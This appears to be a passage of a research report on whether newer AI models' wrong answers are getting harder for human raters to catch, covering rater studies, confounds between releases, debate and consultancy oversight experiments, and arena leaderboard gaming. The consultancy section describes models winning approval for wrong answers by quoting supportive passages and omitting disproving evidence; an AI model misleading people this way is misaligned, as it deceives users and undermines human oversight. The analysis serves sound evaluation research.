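People detect lies better when they know the context of what they hear. Anderson (2015), in *putting the detective work in lie detection*, reports that accurate detection depends more on what people say than on how they say it, and that police interviews work better when the interviewer considers the answers in light of the facts. According to Levine, people outside the laboratory discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what someone said, and rarely by watching the speaker.

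Claims of accuracy far above 54% are disputed. In 2014, Levine and colleagues reported exceptionally accurate judgments by expert interrogators, but Vrij and colleagues dismissed the result as an artifact of the method. Levine and Blair reply in *Accurate expert deception detection* (2018) that high accuracy is possible when the content of a statement is informative in its context and the interrogator can seek an honest confession. A rater who reads a stored answer cannot obtain a confession, so if confessions produce the highest figures, those figures do not show what a rater could achieve.

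An experiment on fact-checking comes much closer to the rating of AI answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half the claims were true. Each participant judged 20 claims without a time limit. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and some instead saw the claim with a true-or-false verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). ChatGPT's verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims.

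| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The passages raised accuracy by 14 points, even though the claims were hard. Evidence therefore helps people judge written statements, but it takes longer to use. Participants spent about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

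The explanation gave the same overall accuracy, but only because ChatGPT was usually right. When it was wrong, people who read the explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim. They could answer only true or false, so every wrong answer in these cases agreed with ChatGPT, which makes the false approval rate 65%. The false rejection rate was 13%.

The earlier formulas then give a d′ of about 0.7 and a bias of about −0.8, compared with 0.2 and −0.2 for the lie judges. People told right explanations from wrong ones better than lie judges told truths from lies, but they were much more biased towards approval. Their most common reasons were that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and that they knew nothing about the subject.

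Some of the 65% comes from the claims rather than the explanations. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people, as the 49% without help shows. There were also few judgments, because each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations. The margin of error on the 35% is about 11 points, based on the spread between the 16 people in that group.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies, showing one group ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim and another group the passages together with the explanation. Both groups were less likely to be misled by ChatGPT, but neither was significantly more accurate overall than people who read only the passages.

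### Confidence in AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measures how confident people are in a model's answers rather than whether they approve of them. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Subtracting the share of answers that were right from the average estimate gives a version of the approval–correctness gap that reflects the raters' uncertainty. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o on short-answer trivia questions. Most of the 301 participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

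People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and the choice of questions probably contributed to this. The researchers chose questions to make the models' confidence, measured by the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, vary evenly from low to high. The sets therefore contained many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% right. A participant with an accurate idea of how often these models are right in ordinary use could still have been too trusting here.

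In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations across three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy, so a new release that merely writes more could gain approval without getting more answers right. The model's probabilities also contained information about correctness that the original explanations left out. Wording that expressed doubt when those probabilities were low reduced people's overestimate of the model's accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

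### Wrong answers when people can check

The participants in these experiments could not look things up, but those in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) could. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose answer appeared automatically, and let them consult any other source they liked. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. For each person, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress. The chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is plausible if one overlooks the word "single".

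Access to the web did not stop people from relying on wrong answers. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not, but participants chose their own sources, so the sources may not have caused the difference. Participants earned £0.10 per question, which gave them little reason to spend time checking, and six rather tricky questions are a narrow test.

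Yazan and colleagues also compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often. The earlier experiment found that models trained for warmth made more errors, but it did not include human judges. The chatbot comparison partly fills that gap, because it suggests that a friendlier tone can also make people more likely to accept errors.

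Labels that tell users how far to trust an answer seem to have a modest effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answers to gardening, mathematical and medical questions. Some answers came with indicators of the chatbot's confidence or sources, and others had none. The indicators slightly shifted people's first impressions of accuracy, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Such labels may also discourage people from checking answers themselves. One of eight users interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so the user would not need to.

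The highest error rate in Wen and colleagues' experiment, 58.5% on a two-way choice, is worse than any of these results. People judging whether statements are lies are wrong 46% of the time when half the statements are lies. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the error rate would have been 39% if ChatGPT had been right half the time and the false approval and false rejection rates had stayed the same.

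Truth bias alone cannot explain an error rate of 58.5%, because a rater who accepts every answer is wrong only half the time when half the answers are right. But given the margin of error and the unusual training described earlier, this rate is better treated as a warning about what can happen than as typical.

### Choosing a baseline for a rating task

The 54% figure applies to a narrow task, in which people read or watch a conversation and judge whether the speaker is knowingly deceiving them, without being able to check what was said. It could be used cautiously in a study of models that conceal what they know, but it is a poor standard for how well people judge whether an answer is correct.

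Si and colleagues' explanation group, which approved 87% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, is a closer match for raters who read a model's explanation on an unfamiliar subject and have no sources. The 73% figure from the same experiment is more suitable for raters who have the relevant passages and enough time to read them, provided that the claims are similarly hard and half of them are true. None of these figures applies to a programmer running tests or a mathematician checking a proof. The evidence doesn't support a single number for raters who may search the web, because the result depends heavily on whether they choose to search.

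Any overall accuracy figure also needs a comparison with what raters would achieve by approving the same share of answers at random. If they approve a share A and a share c is right, the expected accuracy is

Ac + (1 − A)(1 − c)

In Si and colleagues' explanation group, the model was right 78% of the time, and the participants' approval rate works out at about 82%. Approving answers at random at that rate would have given 68% accuracy, six points below the group's actual 74%. If the model were right 90% of the time and people's error rates stayed the same, they would reach 82% accuracy, against 78% for random approval, but would still accept 65% of the wrong answers.

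A developer can use published baselines to check whether a panel's results are plausible, but each comes from different people judging different material. For measuring changes between releases, the better baseline is the same panel's false approval rate on stored answers from an earlier model.

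## Separating harder tasks from more convincing answers

Suppose a panel approves 40% of an old model's stored mistakes and 52% of a new model's. The same people judged both sets in the same wave, so a change in the raters can't explain the difference. The new model may have learned to write more convincing mistakes, but its mistakes could also be harder to catch because evaluators gave it harder questions or because it no longer makes obvious mistakes.

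### How the mix of mistakes can change

Evaluators tend to give newer models harder questions, because the old ones become uninformative once models answer nearly all of them correctly. If one release is tested on school arithmetic and the next on graduate chemistry, raters who can check a sum but not a chemical synthesis will probably approve more of the second release's mistakes.

However, harder questions don't always raise false approval. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often a range of models solved it. On harder problems, the checkers rejected more correct answers, but their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. If people behaved the same way, harder questions would lower the approval–correctness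 gap by increasing false rejection and raise it by reducing correctness. A developer therefore can't correct for harder questions by assuming they shift the results in a known direction.

Giving every release the same questions removes this problem but leaves another. Better models may fix their obvious errors first, so the errors that remain are harder to spot. Suppose raters approve 20% of easy-to-spot mistakes and 60% of hard-to-spot ones, whichever model makes them:

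| | Easy-to-spot mistakes | Hard-to-spot mistakes | Mistakes approved | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 50 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 40% |
| New model | 10 | 40 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 52% |

False approval rises by 12 points, although no mistake became more convincing. People who use the new model are better off because they accept 26 mistakes instead of 40 on the same questions.

Differences of this size between kinds of mistake are realistic, at least for an AI checker. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a test in which a model checked wrong answers it had not written. The model accepted 31% of the most plausible ones, 11% of the less plausible ones and 2% of answers unrelated to the question. It accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout, so the differences came from the mistakes and not from general leniency. Some evidence also suggests that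 obvious errors disappear first. In all three models that Pang and colleagues trained, rewarding correctness removed a larger share of obvious errors than of elusive ones.

### The nearest thing to a study across releases

A different group, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, compared 32 models from three families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Ten were OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. Some were "raw" models, trained only to predict text. The others were "shaped-up", the researchers' term for models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

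The models worked on five kinds of task:

| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3–20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the starting city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings of difficulty |
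| Transforms | Edit or reformat information, such as a conference schedule | Length of the text and amount of change |

The number of carries in an addition can't be compared with the number of letters in an anagram, so the researchers ran a first human study to put the difficulty of all five tasks on one scale. Each question's score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of people that participants expected to get it wrong, not an actual failure rate. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "acknowledgements" scores 97. The researchers gave the models each question in 15 different wordings and graded about 4.2 million answers with automatic rules.

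Larger and shaped-up models gave more right answers, but they didn't become reliable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest questions.

Newer models may not eliminate obvious errors first. If a model improves mostly on hard questions, a growing share of its remaining mistakes will be on easy ones. Where easy questions are also easy to check, as in addition, that shift would lower false approval. But hard questions are not always hard to check. A long anagram is hard to solve, yet anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. A developer therefore has to measure, for each task, how the mix of easy-to-check and hard-to-check errors changed.

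In a second human study, participants labelled each model output correct, incorrect or "avoidant" (giving no real answer). They could also say they were unsure. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks where people labelled wrong answers correct rarely enough for safe use. People could tell when a question was hard but still often accepted wrong answers to it. The news site Futurism reports that between 10% and 40% of participants' judgments were wrong, a figure that may combine false approvals with other errors.

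Zhou and colleagues show how the models' answers changed across releases and, separately, how often people accept wrong answers. They plot these human results by difficulty, not by model, so the plots don't show whether people accepted wrong answers from newer models more often.

### When models stop declining to answer

The biggest change across the GPT models was a shift from avoiding questions they couldn't answer correctly to giving plausible wrong answers. Early models often avoided such questions, usually by producing text that wasn't an answer at all. Avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4. The LLaMA models showed a weaker version of the same shift.

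This can widen the approval–correctness gap without any change in how convincing the wrong answers are. Take two invented releases that each face the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Avoided | Wrong | Approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 46% | 6 points |
| New model | 55 | 5 | 40 | 69.5% | 14.5 points |

In both cases, raters approve 90% of right answers, half of wrong answers and no avoidant ones. The gap more than doubles because the new model has replaced avoidant answers with wrong ones, half of which raters approve.

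The false approval rate depends on how the developer counts avoidance. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, false approval rises from 17% to 44%. If it doesn't, the rate stays at 50%. The second count is the better test of whether mistakes have become more convincing, but on its own it doesn't show that users now receive twice as many wrong answers. The developer should therefore report avoidance as a third category. Zhou and colleagues do this with a separate measure, wrong answers as a share of wrong and avoidant answers combined, which rises from 33% to 89% in the example.

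The new wrong answers may also differ in kind from the old ones. Many are on questions that the old model would have avoided, perhaps because it knew least about them. A wrong guess about an obscure city could be harder for a rater to catch than a slip in simple arithmetic. So even when avoidance doesn't count as a mistake, the shift from avoiding questions to answering them can change the mix of mistakes that raters see.

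### Age and limits of the evidence

The participants were mostly non-experts, so the study provides little evidence of how often specialists would accept the same mistakes. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from outside researchers, who raised further objections. Andreas Kaltenbrunner pointed out that additions, anagrams and geographical puzzles are particularly hard for language models and doubted that many people use the models for them. Pablo Haya noted that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did much better on example prompts that GPT-4 had failed. His test was informal, but the study included no models that reason this way or use outside tools, as leading models now do.

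No one seems to have published a repeat of the second human study with releases from 2025 or 2026. Pang and colleagues tested people, but on only one model, before and after training. *Variation in Verification* covers more models but uses AI checkers instead of people. It found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch than weaker models'. Harder problems alone can't easily explain this, because problem difficulty had no consistent effect on whether the checkers caught mistakes. But stronger models may make fewer obvious mistakes at every level of difficulty, so the finding doesn't show that their writing was more persuasive.

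### Comparing mistakes on the same questions

The simplest control is to give every release the same questions. This prevents a harder test from being mistaken for a more persuasive model, but as the first example shows, it doesn't keep the mix of mistakes constant.

A stricter comparison uses only the questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the old model also missed all 50 questions that the new model missed in the first example, and that how easily raters spot a mistake depends only on the question. On those questions, both models' mistakes have the same mix of 10 easy and 40 hard, so raters approve 52% of each model's wrong answers and the apparent rise disappears.

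Wen and colleagues calculated false approval this way, so a change in which questions the models missed can't explain the increases of 18 to 24 points they found. The comparison was best controlled in their reading task, where each question had only two options. When both versions of the model were wrong, they had chosen the same answer, so raters could only be responding to the arguments for it.

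Comparing two models only on questions they both got wrong holds the question constant, but one model's mistakes may still be less serious than the other's. In programming, one wrong program may crash on the first test, while another fails only in a rare case. If the newer model wrote the second program and raters approve it more often, the model may have come closer to a correct solution without getting better at disguising errors. In the pair of programs at the start of this report, the one that fooled the rater was also less wrong.

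Comparing only the questions that both models missed also leaves little data. If the old model misses 300 of 1,000 questions and the new one misses 100, both missed at most 100. The questions that five successive releases all missed would be fewer still, and probably untypical. A developer can compare neighbouring releases instead, but each pair then uses different questions, so adding up the changes doesn't give a reliable total for the whole series. Either way, the comparison discards the new model's mistakes on questions that the old model got right, although users will encounter those too.

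When each answer gets one verdict, only the questions on which the old and new models' verdicts differ provide evidence of a change. Suppose both models get the same 50 questions wrong. Raters approve only the old model's answer on 12 of them, approve only the new model's on 20, and give both answers the same verdict on the other 18. False approval has risen by 16 percentage points, but if the models were equally convincing, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur by chance about one time in five.

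### Matching and reweighting by verification difficulty

A developer who can measure how hard each mistake is to spot doesn't need both models to miss the same questions. One option is matching, which pairs each of the new model's mistakes with an equally hard-to-spot mistake from the old model. Another is reweighting, which keeps all the mistakes but calculates what false approval would be if every release had the same mix:

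reweighted f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the false approval rates at each difficulty level, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are each level's share of a fixed reference mix. In the first example, the old model's mix is half easy and half hard. Applying that mix to the new model's rates gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, the same as the old model's rate.

If the mistakes had become more convincing, reweighting would remove only part of the rise. Suppose raters approve 25% of the new model's easy-to-spot mistakes and 70% of its hard-to-spot ones. Its raw false approval rate is 61%, which is 21 points above the old model's. Reweighted to the old model's mix, the rate is 47.5%, so 7.5 of those points come from more convincing mistakes and 13.5 from the change of mix. If the new model's mix is the reference, more convincing mistakes account for 9 points instead of 7.5. Either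 mix is valid, but a developer should choose one and keep it for the whole series.

The reweighted figure can become very noisy when the new model rarely makes one kind of mistake. If it makes only two easy-to-spot mistakes, raters' verdicts on those two answers determine half of the result. If it makes none, the developer can't calculate the figure without guessing how raters would have judged such mistakes.

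Measuring verification difficulty is the hardest part. A developer can't base the measure on raters' verdicts on the answers under study, because a mistake that became more convincing would move from the "easy" group to the "hard" group, and controlling for difficulty would then erase the effect being studied. Instead, experts could rewrite each mistake in a standard, neutral form, such as "the program fails when the queue is empty", and a separate panel could try to spot it. The developer could also record how long a specialist with full access to tools needs to find the mistake. Both methods are expensive, and neither completely separates the substance of a mistake from its presentation.

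Small panels also produce unreliable labels. Under Pang and colleagues' four-out-of-five rule, an error that people catch 60% of the time would still be labeled obvious about a third of the time by chance.

Mislabelling matters more than one might expect. Suppose that in the first example each mistake has an 80% chance of receiving the right label. The measured rates would be:

| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard | Reweighted to half and half |
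|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 28% | 52% | 40% |
| New model | 40% | 58% | 49% |

The new model's mistakes falsely appear more convincing at both levels. It makes so few easy-to-spot mistakes that half of those labeled "easy" are actually hard to spot, compared with a fifth for the old model. Reweighting removes only about three of the 12 points it should. A rise that remains after matching or reweighting is therefore weak evidence that answers have become more convincing, unless the developer also knows how accurate the labels are.

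### Statistical models with question effects

The mixed-effects model described earlier gives each question its own effect on approval. In principle, this lets the developer tell whether wrong answers look right because of the question or because of the release. How well this works depends on how the developer estimates the question effects.

If the analysis estimates each effect freely, its estimate of the difference between two releases depends only on questions that both got wrong. This is another form of the both-wrong comparison, but it can include many releases and adjust for lenient raters at the same time. It has the same weakness when two models make different mistakes on the same question.

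The more common version treats the question effects as random draws from a single population. This makes the estimate more precise because it can also use questions that only one release missed, but it assumes that those questions are, on average, no harder to check than the others. If better models fix their obvious errors first, that assumption is false, and the estimated effect of the new release will probably include part of the change in the mix of missed questions. Adding a term for how often outside models miss each question can reduce this bias, to the extent that the questions they miss most often are also the hardest to check. *Variation in Verification* suggests that this relationship may be weak.

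### Assigning both models the same wrong answer

A developer can tell both models to argue for the same wrong answer instead of waiting for natural mistakes. The question and the error are then identical, so any difference in approval comes from the arguments. This also works on models that rarely make mistakes, because the developer can assign as many wrong answers as necessary.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how non-experts might supervise more knowledgeable models. Their two-option questions came from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. A model with access to the story was assigned one of the two answers and argued for it to a judge who couldn't see the story. In "consultancy", a single model made its case over three rounds and replied to the judge's questions. In "debate",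 two models argued for opposite answers. An automatic tool marked which quotations really appeared in the story.

Consultancy is the better match for ordinary use because a user usually decides whether to accept one model's answer without hearing an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison.

In the main human test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts. They chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Consultants sometimes argued for the right answer, so the 22% could include right answers that judges rejected as well as wrong answers they approved. If consultants argued for the wrong answer in half the consultancies, the false approval rate was at most about 44%, and it was that high only if judges never rejected a right answer.

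Most of the misleading consultants succeeded by leaving out evidence. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. The consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Only 14% involved a judge who accepted the consultant's answer without being offered plausible evidence.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making models more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. When a consultant argued one side unopposed to an AI judge, this selection helped wrong answers more than right ones, so the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, where the judge heard both sides, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts.

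People also found weaker models less persuasive. Judges' accuracy differed less between right-answer and wrong-answer consultancies when consultants based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4-Turbo. This is close to the comparison a developer would want between releases, but the weaker models answered a separate set of questions and had received different amounts of selection for persuasiveness. AI judges would not have been a good substitute for people here. Their ratings implied that Claude 2.1 would win about 69% of debates against GPT-3.5, but people found the two about equally persuasive.

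A developer who adapts this test should keep the story, the wrong answer, the judge's access to evidence and the word limit the same for every release. The word limit prevents a model from gaining approval just by writing more, but if the newer model writes more in ordinary use, the test will miss any approval it gains that way. Each model should also argue for right answers, so the developer can tell whether a newer model is more misleading or raises approval of right and wrong answers alike.

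Assigned answers measure how well a model can convince people of something false, but not how often it does. Suppose an old model convinces judges of 30% of its assigned wrong answers and a new one convinces them of 50%. Suppose also that the old model gets 20% of ordinary questions wrong and the new one gets 5% wrong. If their natural mistakes are as convincing as their assigned wrong answers, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved falls from 6% to 2.5%.

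Natural mistakes may not be as convincing as assigned wrong answers, however. A model assigned a wrong answer may be able to produce the right one, and can then avoid the evidence against its case. A model that has made an honest mistake might quote evidence that contradicts its answer. Tests that assign wrong answers also depend on whether the model defends them. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and adjusted their prompts and choice of wrong answers to reduce this. A new release that concedes more often would appear less convincing even if its ordinary mistakes had become harder to catch, so a developer should count concessions separately.

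Letting a model choose which answer to defend comes closer to its normal behaviour, because it then argues for a wrong answer only when it picks one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls this "open consultancy" and tests it with AI judges. But two releases will pick wrong answers on different questions, so open consultancy brings back the difference in difficulty that assigning answers removed.

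## What public preference leaderboards can and cannot show

Public leaderboards collect people's judgments of AI models across releases. Chatbot Arena, the best known, has gathered millions of votes on AI answers since 2023 and covers most major models. But its votes record preferences, which can't be compared with correctness the way an approval rate can.

### From votes to ratings

In an arena, a user types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then sees the models' names.

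A simple win rate would be unfair to a model that mostly faced strong opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which also appears in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Reward models rely on the same formula to predict a rater's choice between two answers. The arena finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, then usually converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which

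P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their decisive votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. A 400-point lead raises this to 91%, or odds of ten to one.

Only the differences between ratings have meaning. Suppose an arena has ten models and sets their average rating at 1,000. If it adds a weak model rated 400 points below that average and resets the average to 1,000, the other ten each gain about 36 points, even though voters' preferences among them haven't changed.

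Subtracting a benchmark score from an arena rating is meaningless. If a model has a rating of 1,350 and answers 80% of test questions correctly, the difference has no unit, and it would change by 1,000 if the arena had set the average rating at zero instead of 1,000. An approval rate of 85% can be compared with a correctness rate of 80% because both are shares of the same answers.

Ratings can also miss the change a developer wants to detect. If every company's wrong answers became more convincing at the same pace, raters would approve more mistakes, but the ratings could stay the same because no model would gain an advantage over the others.

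Comparing releases over time is also difficult because arenas retire old models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Two releases that never met can still be compared through shared opponents, but this assumes that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C), even when different voters judged the matches on different prompts.

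### Comparing ratings with a capability measure

A developer can instead ask whether voters like a model more than its ability would predict. This involves fitting a line through many models' ratings and their scores on an independent measure of capability:

rating = a + b × capability + residual

The residual is the part of a model's rating that capability doesn't predict. Suppose one company's first release is rated 10 points above its predicted rating and its second 40 points above. That 30-point rise alone would turn an even match into a 54% chance of winning. If the newer model's extra appeal comes from convincing mistakes, its residual should rise like this.

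However, a residual includes everything voters like that the capability measure leaves out, including tone, speed, clear explanations and a willingness to answer. If a company fixed its model's stiff prose, the residual would rise even if voters overlooked no more mistakes than before.

Errors in the capability measure can also produce a false trend. Random error makes the fitted line too flat, so strong models tend to appear above it and weak ones below. If the true slope is 10 rating points per point of capability and the fitted slope is 8, a company whose models improve by 10 capability points will gain about 20 points of residual only because the line is too flat. Because newer models are usually stronger, this looks like growing persuasiveness. Benchmark contamination has the opposite effect because it raises the capability score, which lowers the residual.

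The line also absorbs any change that all companies share. If more capable models generally make more convincing mistakes, the slope becomes steeper and the effect does not appear in the residuals. At best, the method can show that one company's models have gained more unexplained appeal than another's.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compares the model ranking on Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs, with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rank correlation across 38 models was 0.72, so rank on the index accounts for about half of the variation in rank on the arena. The rest could reflect the quality of the models' French, voters' tastes, sampling noise or wrong answers that sounded convincing.

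Requiring the same version on both lists left only 38 of 116 models that could be matched. This requirement matters because a company can enter one version of a model in an arena and release another.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Meta did this in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes statements from LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, and from Meta, whose launch announcement credited "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417. That rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

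The version of Maverick that people could download was different from the experimental one tested on LMArena. LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was a custom model optimized for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the matches and added the released version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post of 11 April that puts the released version in 32nd place. Several older models ranked above it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

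According to AiNews, Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", and users noticed that the released one lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. The fall of 30 places shows how far tuning for voters can move a model up the ranking. It doesn't show that the experimental version made more mistakes, since that version may have given much the same information in a livelier way. Anyone who combined the experimental version's rating with the released version's benchmark scores would also have found a large residual that described neither model.

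Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. Companies could test many variants at once and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear in fewer matches than its competitors.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. If a company submitted 27 identical copies and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

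LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, since the difference is 17 points and its margin of error is about 30. But a company that can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the advantage. Using a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any company could submit variants, within the site's capacity, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024.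 It promised that whenever a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating two effects as one. A lucky score fades as votes accumulate, but a variant that voters prefer keeps its advantage. LMArena's operators welcome the second effect, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

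Picking the most popular of 27 variants is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with people in place of the reward model. Its effect on correctness depends on what voters reward. It can favour mistakes that voters overlook, and fresh votes from similar people would not reveal the problem.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with different amounts of arena data. Raising the share of arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. One would expect this pattern if training improved a model's appeal more than its ability. However, as LMArena pointed out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result reflects that judge's preferences rather than people's.

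### Adjusting ratings for style

Arenas have tried to remove the effect of presentation by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model. This is called style control, and LMArena introduced a version in 2024. For each match, the analyst measures how much the two answers differ in features such as length or bold text, and fits

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + ...)

Each Δ is the difference in one feature, measured in standard deviations, and each γ is that feature's association with winning. The adjusted ranking is based on the strengths that remain after accounting for these features.

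Zilinskas and colleagues applied this to Compar:IA, the arena Zilinskas works for, which already adjusts its public ranking by default. They collected 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner and reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting. Their full model, which covers formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure, used the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

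In the full model, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even match, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, equivalent to about 18 rating points. The corresponding increases in odds were 17% for vocabulary variety and 8% for length.

The estimate for bold text was 27% when bold was the only style feature in the statistical model and 19% when the model included other kinds of formatting. Long answers tend to have more bold text, headings and lists, and the data can't fully separate them. The association was much weaker when users had asked more than one question before voting (3%, against 16% for a single question). People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of an AI model's work, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

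Small effects on each vote can change ranks a lot. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the arena's public ranking in July 2026, which uses a simpler adjustment, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead may see these changes as corrections. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by checking whether the adjusted rankings agree better with capability tests that don't use votes. The table gives rank correlations for five of the seven tests.

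| Capability test | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven tests. The full adjustment lowered it on six and raised it only on the programming test, where just ten models could be matched. All of these differences could be due to chance, and GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the models matched to the Epoch index. Still, if style control mainly removed a bias that hid the models' real abilities, agreement would probably have improved on most tests.

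One explanation is that style control also removes real quality. Suppose a user asks how to cancel a contract. One answer gives the general rule, while the other adds three exceptions in a list with the deadlines in bold. If the second wins because it is more complete, the regression still counts this as a win for a longer answer with more formatting, and lowers the scores of all models that tend to write such answers. Including each model's overall strength in the regression doesn't prevent this, because the same model's answers vary in completeness.

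The votes can't show how much of the adjustment is bias and how much is quality. Models with higher raw ratings use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which fits both explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together, and running an experiment that changes an answer's formatting while keeping its content fixed.

Ratings would not measure correctness even if they were perfectly adjusted for style. The adjustment would discount some votes for a correct explanation in a well-organized list, but none for a false claim in plain prose.

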